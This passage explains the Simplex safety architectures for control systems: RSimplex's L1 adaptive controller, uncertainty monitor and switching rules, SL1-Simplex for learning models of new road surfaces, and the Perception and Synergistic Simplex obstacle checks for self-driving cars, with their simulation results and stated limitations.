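Hovakimyan set out L1 adaptive control with Chengyu Cao in a 2010 book. In RSimplex, the controller has four parts:

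- **State predictor.** This is a running simulation of the plant, x̂′ = Ax + Bu + σ̂ − α(x̂ − x). Here x̂ is the predicted state, σ̂ is the current estimate of f, and α is a positive constant that pulls the prediction towards the measured state x.
- **Adaptation law.** This adjusts σ̂ to reduce the prediction error. If the plant moves ahead of the prediction, σ̂ increases. The adaptation gain Γ sets the speed, and the law keeps σ̂ within the known limit on f.
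- **Low-pass filter.** This passes the slowly varying part of σ̂ and blocks most of the fast part.
- **Nominal feedback.** This is the ordinary safety command Kx. The controller subtracts the filtered estimate from it and sends the result to the plant.

The filter lets the controller estimate quickly without sending every rapid fluctuation in the estimate to the actuators. Wang and colleagues used a fast estimator in their simulations, with Γ set to a million.

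An actuator can directly cancel only a disturbance that acts through the same channel as its commands. Extra friction on a pendulum cart is a force along the track, so the motor can push against it. For other disturbances, a better filter isn't enough, and engineers also have to adjust the feedback K.

### Detecting damage while the software is failing

While the complex controller is in charge, a separate uncertainty monitor estimates f. It has to work even if the complex controller is sending nonsense. A plant with one state, x′ = u + f, is enough to show how it does this. The monitor stores a number z and computes

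z′ = −ωz − ω²x − ωu, with output σ̂ = z + ωx,

where ω is the filter's bandwidth, roughly the fastest variation it lets through. Differentiating the output and substituting for x′ gives

σ̂′ = ω(f − σ̂).

The command u cancels out because the monitor subtracts its known effect, so the monitor's output is exactly f after a low-pass filter, however bad the command. Wang and colleagues prove this for the general model. They also simulated a pendulum cart under random commands. When they raised its friction after four seconds, the monitor's output crossed the alarm threshold almost immediately.

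The decision module switches to the safety controller under either of two rules. (It can also switch simply because a command is late or has the wrong data type.)

- **The uncertainty rule** applies when the monitor's output is larger than a healthy plant could produce. The threshold comes from passing the healthy plant's limit on |f| through the same filter, so a healthy plant never exceeds it if the limit is correct.
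- **The envelope rule** applies when the state reaches the edge of the safety envelope and is moving outwards.

The uncertainty rule cannot detect software failures because the command cancels out. The envelope rule has to catch those, along with any damage the monitor misses.

### A smaller envelope

After the switch, the safety controller can't cancel f perfectly, because the filter holds back the fast part. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the real plant with an ideal one that starts from the same state and has no disturbance. They prove that the distance between the two trajectories never exceeds a bound ε that engineers can calculate in advance.

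They then shrink the original ellipsoid to a smaller envelope whose states are all at least ε from the original boundary. The ideal trajectory stays inside the smaller envelope, and the real trajectory stays within ε of the ideal one, so the real plant stays inside the original ellipsoid.

For any states to remain, ε must be less than 1/√λmax(P), where λmax(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P. This bound is the length of the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis, the distance from its centre to the nearest point on its surface. It is about 0.74 for the two-dimensional plant in the first section.

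The one-state plant shows how much the filter matters. Suppose |f| ≤ 2|x| + 1, the limit is |x| ≤ 1 and the ordinary safety controller is u = −x. No starting state is safe with this controller. In the worst case f = 2x + 1, so x′ = x + 1, and even a plant that starts at x = 0 exceeds the limit after about 0.7 seconds.

RSimplex's simpler controller subtracts the monitor's output directly, u = −x − σ̂. The gap e between the real and ideal trajectories then obeys

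e′ = −e + (f − σ̂),

so only the part of f that the filter missed can push them apart. Let δ be the largest gap that a disturbance of size 1 could cause, multiplied by the 2 in the limit on |f|. For this filter,

δ = 4ω^(−ω/(ω−1)).

While the plant is within its limit, |f| is at most 3, so the gap is at most 1.5δ. Switching is safe at any state where |x| + 1.5δ is less than 1.

| Filter bandwidth ω (radians per second) | δ | Largest gap ε | Safe to switch up to | Delay that makes the loop unstable |
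|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 135 ms |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 15 ms |

The last column shows the drawback of the larger envelope. In this example, the command responds to a change in x with a gain of 1 + ω, which is 11 for the slower filter and 101 for the faster one. A stronger response reduces the delay the loop can tolerate between computing a command and applying it, even with no disturbance. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a high bandwidth can reduce the stability margin, the amount of delay or other error that a control loop can tolerate.

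The full L1 controller adds a term to ε for errors in the estimate. This term is proportional to 1/√Γ, so increasing Γ a hundredfold makes it ten times smaller.

Wang and colleagues also offer a way to recover some of the lost space. Engineers can design several safety controllers, each with its own ellipsoid, and use the union of the ellipsoids as the envelope. When the decision module switches, it picks a controller whose ellipsoid contains the current state.

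### The aircraft simulations

Wang and colleagues tested RSimplex on a simulated aircraft with two states, the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the pitch rate. The command moved the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down. They represented damage by tripling the disturbance.

They ran this failure 5,000 times with different starting states and failure times. The uncertainty rule detected 99.9% of the failures within 0.2 seconds. This is strong evidence that the rule detects this type of failure quickly, but the runs didn't include other types.

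In another test, the uncertainty rule missed a failure. The new disturbance was again three times as large as the normal one, but it oscillated 150 times a second. The filter reduced it to about a tenth of its size, so the monitor registered it as weaker than the normal disturbance. Wang and colleagues argue that the envelope rule would still keep the aircraft safe if such a failure drove it towards the edge of the envelope, although the aircraft would take much longer to settle.

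The most demanding test combined software and physical failures, with the L1 controller as the safety controller. At 0.25 seconds the complex controller began sending random commands. The uncertainty rule did not react, as the theory predicts, and the envelope rule switched controllers at 0.56 seconds. Physical failures followed at 1 and 2 seconds, but the aircraft returned to its resting state. It briefly left the smaller envelope but stayed inside the original one.

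In a variant with three safety controllers, Wang and colleagues moved the first physical failure forward to 0.6 seconds. This time the uncertainty rule triggered the switch before the aircraft reached the edge of the larger envelope.

These results confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. The simulated disturbances all acted through the elevator's channel, where they are easiest to cancel, and the controller received exact measurements. Wang and colleagues report no flight tests of RSimplex.

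### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee requires engineers to assume a bound on the effect of damage before they know what the damage will be. If the bound is too low, the real trajectory can stray by more than ε, and if it is very high, the envelope may shrink to nothing. The analysis also treats the plant's safe limits as fixed, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that serious damage would probably change them. A cracked wing, for example, might not bear a load that was safe before.

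RSimplex does nothing to keep its verified parts running, so it needs separate hardware or some other protection. It also requires more verification than the original Simplex, because the monitor and the adaptive controller are new.

Accurate measurement may be the hardest requirement to meet. The monitor needs the plant's full state, and it amplifies sudden measurement errors because its output contains the term ωx. In the one-state example with a bandwidth of 100, a jump of 0.01 in the reading changes the estimate of f by 1. A faster filter therefore makes the system more sensitive to noise as well as to delay.

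The RSimplex model excludes sensor and actuator failures. It also sets no limit on the size of a command, although a real elevator has a limited range of motion.

A later project poster, *Against Coordinated Cyber and Physical Attacks*, by Wang, Hovakimyan, Sha and one other author, begins to address false sensor readings. It adds an emergency controller that works without feedback when an attack has corrupted the sensors needed to determine the plant's state. It also describes an L1 controller that samples at more than one rate, which can reveal certain attacks that are hard to detect at a single rate. The researchers simulated one such attack, in which false GPS signals corrupted a drone's altitude reading.

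### SL1-Simplex: learning a model of a new road

When a car drives from asphalt onto snow, its dynamics can change so much that no useful limit on f covers both surfaces, even if the car is undamaged. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by letting the safety controller change its model. Hovakimyan and Sha were the third and fourth of its five authors.

SL1-Simplex stores a model for each surface engineers have prepared for. If the car is on an unfamiliar surface and either the uncertainty rule or the envelope rule applies, the safety controller switches to a model learned from the last few seconds of driving. The learning runs continuously in the background so a model is ready when needed. The L1 controller then compensates for the remaining errors. Because switching too often between stable controllers can make a system unstable, Mao and colleagues also calculate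 a minimum time between switches.

This design's safety limit is on wheel slip, the difference between the car's speed and the speed at which its wheels are turning. Mao and colleagues tested the design on AutoRally, a research platform built around a one-fifth-scale truck. They apparently used the platform's simulator, since they describe setting "simulation vehicle parameters".

On grass, the L1 controller held the vehicle at its target speed of 15 metres per second and kept slip within its limit. An ordinary controller with the same learned model lost control. In a second test, the vehicle drove from dirt and grass onto snow, for which it had no model. It slowed from 10 metres per second to 1 before reaching the snow, learned a new model from its first two seconds there and then sped up to about 4. The L1 controller without model learning failed to keep the vehicle safe on the snow.

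The comparison is good evidence that learning a new model helps, but the vehicle drove only in a straight line on flat ground. The learned model also has a weaker guarantee. For the snow, Mao and colleagues calculated a 70% probability that the error in the learned matrix A was within their chosen bound. The safe arrival also depended on perception, because the vehicle slowed seven metres before the snow. Mao and colleagues assume that its sensors identify the surface accurately.

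### Perception Simplex: checking for missed obstacles

Self-driving cars use neural networks to recognise what is around them, and a network can miss an obstacle even when every sensor works. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them the vehicle failed to detect an obstacle in its path, and in the fourth it disregarded a pedestrian because it kept reclassifying the person. Sha was the last of the paper's seven authors, who also included Hovakimyan and Caccamo.

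Perception Simplex adds a second obstacle detector that engineers can analyse. It uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The detector follows each vertical column of measured points upwards from the ground and marks an obstacle where the slope changes abruptly. From the angles of the beams, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. The detector doesn't need to identify the obstacle, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is.

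If the second detector finds an obstacle that the neural network missed, and the car could hit it, the safety layer brakes. This works only if the car is slow enough to stop in time. Let D be the distance available for stopping, a the car's maximum safe deceleration and L the longest computing delay. The highest safe speed is then

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For the simulated car and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, the safe speed came to 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. Bansal and colleagues used a delay of 10 milliseconds, although their worst-case measurements add up to about 48 milliseconds. The longer delay would lower the safe speed only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

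In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle. A car whose neural network had missed the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start if it was travelling below the safe speed, but collided more often if it was travelling faster.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on recorded data from Waymo's self-driving cars. An automatic check flagged 163 possible misses among 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. After inspecting these by hand, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the detector had split into several parts, which left no real misses. This result is encouraging, but it depends partly on their own judgement, and all the scenes were in clear weather. They estimate that haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

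The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a car that pulls out from the side. It also covers only obstacles that the neural network misses. If the network detects an obstacle and the planning software drives into it anyway, the safety layer does not intervene. The mathematical analysis covers how the detector separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group the points and remove false detections.

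### Synergistic Simplex: using machine learning in the safety layer

Perception Simplex can be too cautious, because its safety layer has no lane information and may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), again with Sha as last author, lets the safety layer use lane positions from the neural network. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but for one in a neighbouring lane it only releases the throttle.

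Bansal and colleagues argue that a safety layer can use unverified information to check a function if neither the information nor the function depends on the other. Then, if only obstacle detection fails, the lane positions are still correct and the original guarantee holds. They prove that the safety layer must not use anything the obstacle detector relies on, because one fault could then disable both.

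The safety layer can also report a missed obstacle to the planning software so the software can plan a new route. The safety layer then brakes only if the new plan is still unsafe.

Bansal and colleagues tested the two links separately:

- With a missed obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car completed 1 of 10 runs under Perception Simplex and 7 of 10 when the safety layer knew the lane positions. There were no collisions.
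- With a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, the neural network alone collided in all 10 runs, while both safety designs stopped every time. In a different simulator, where the planner could respond to warnings, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The researchers have not yet tested both links together, because the driving model in the first simulator couldn't accept warnings from the safety layer. The tests also used stationary obstacles and assumed working sensors and correct lane detection.

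Reliable lane detection is the most questionable of these assumptions. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex, because the safety layer may place a dangerous obstacle in the wrong lane. They treat this as a case that neither design covers. But in their test system, one neural network produced both the lane positions and obstacle detections, so a confusing scene could plausibly disrupt both at once.
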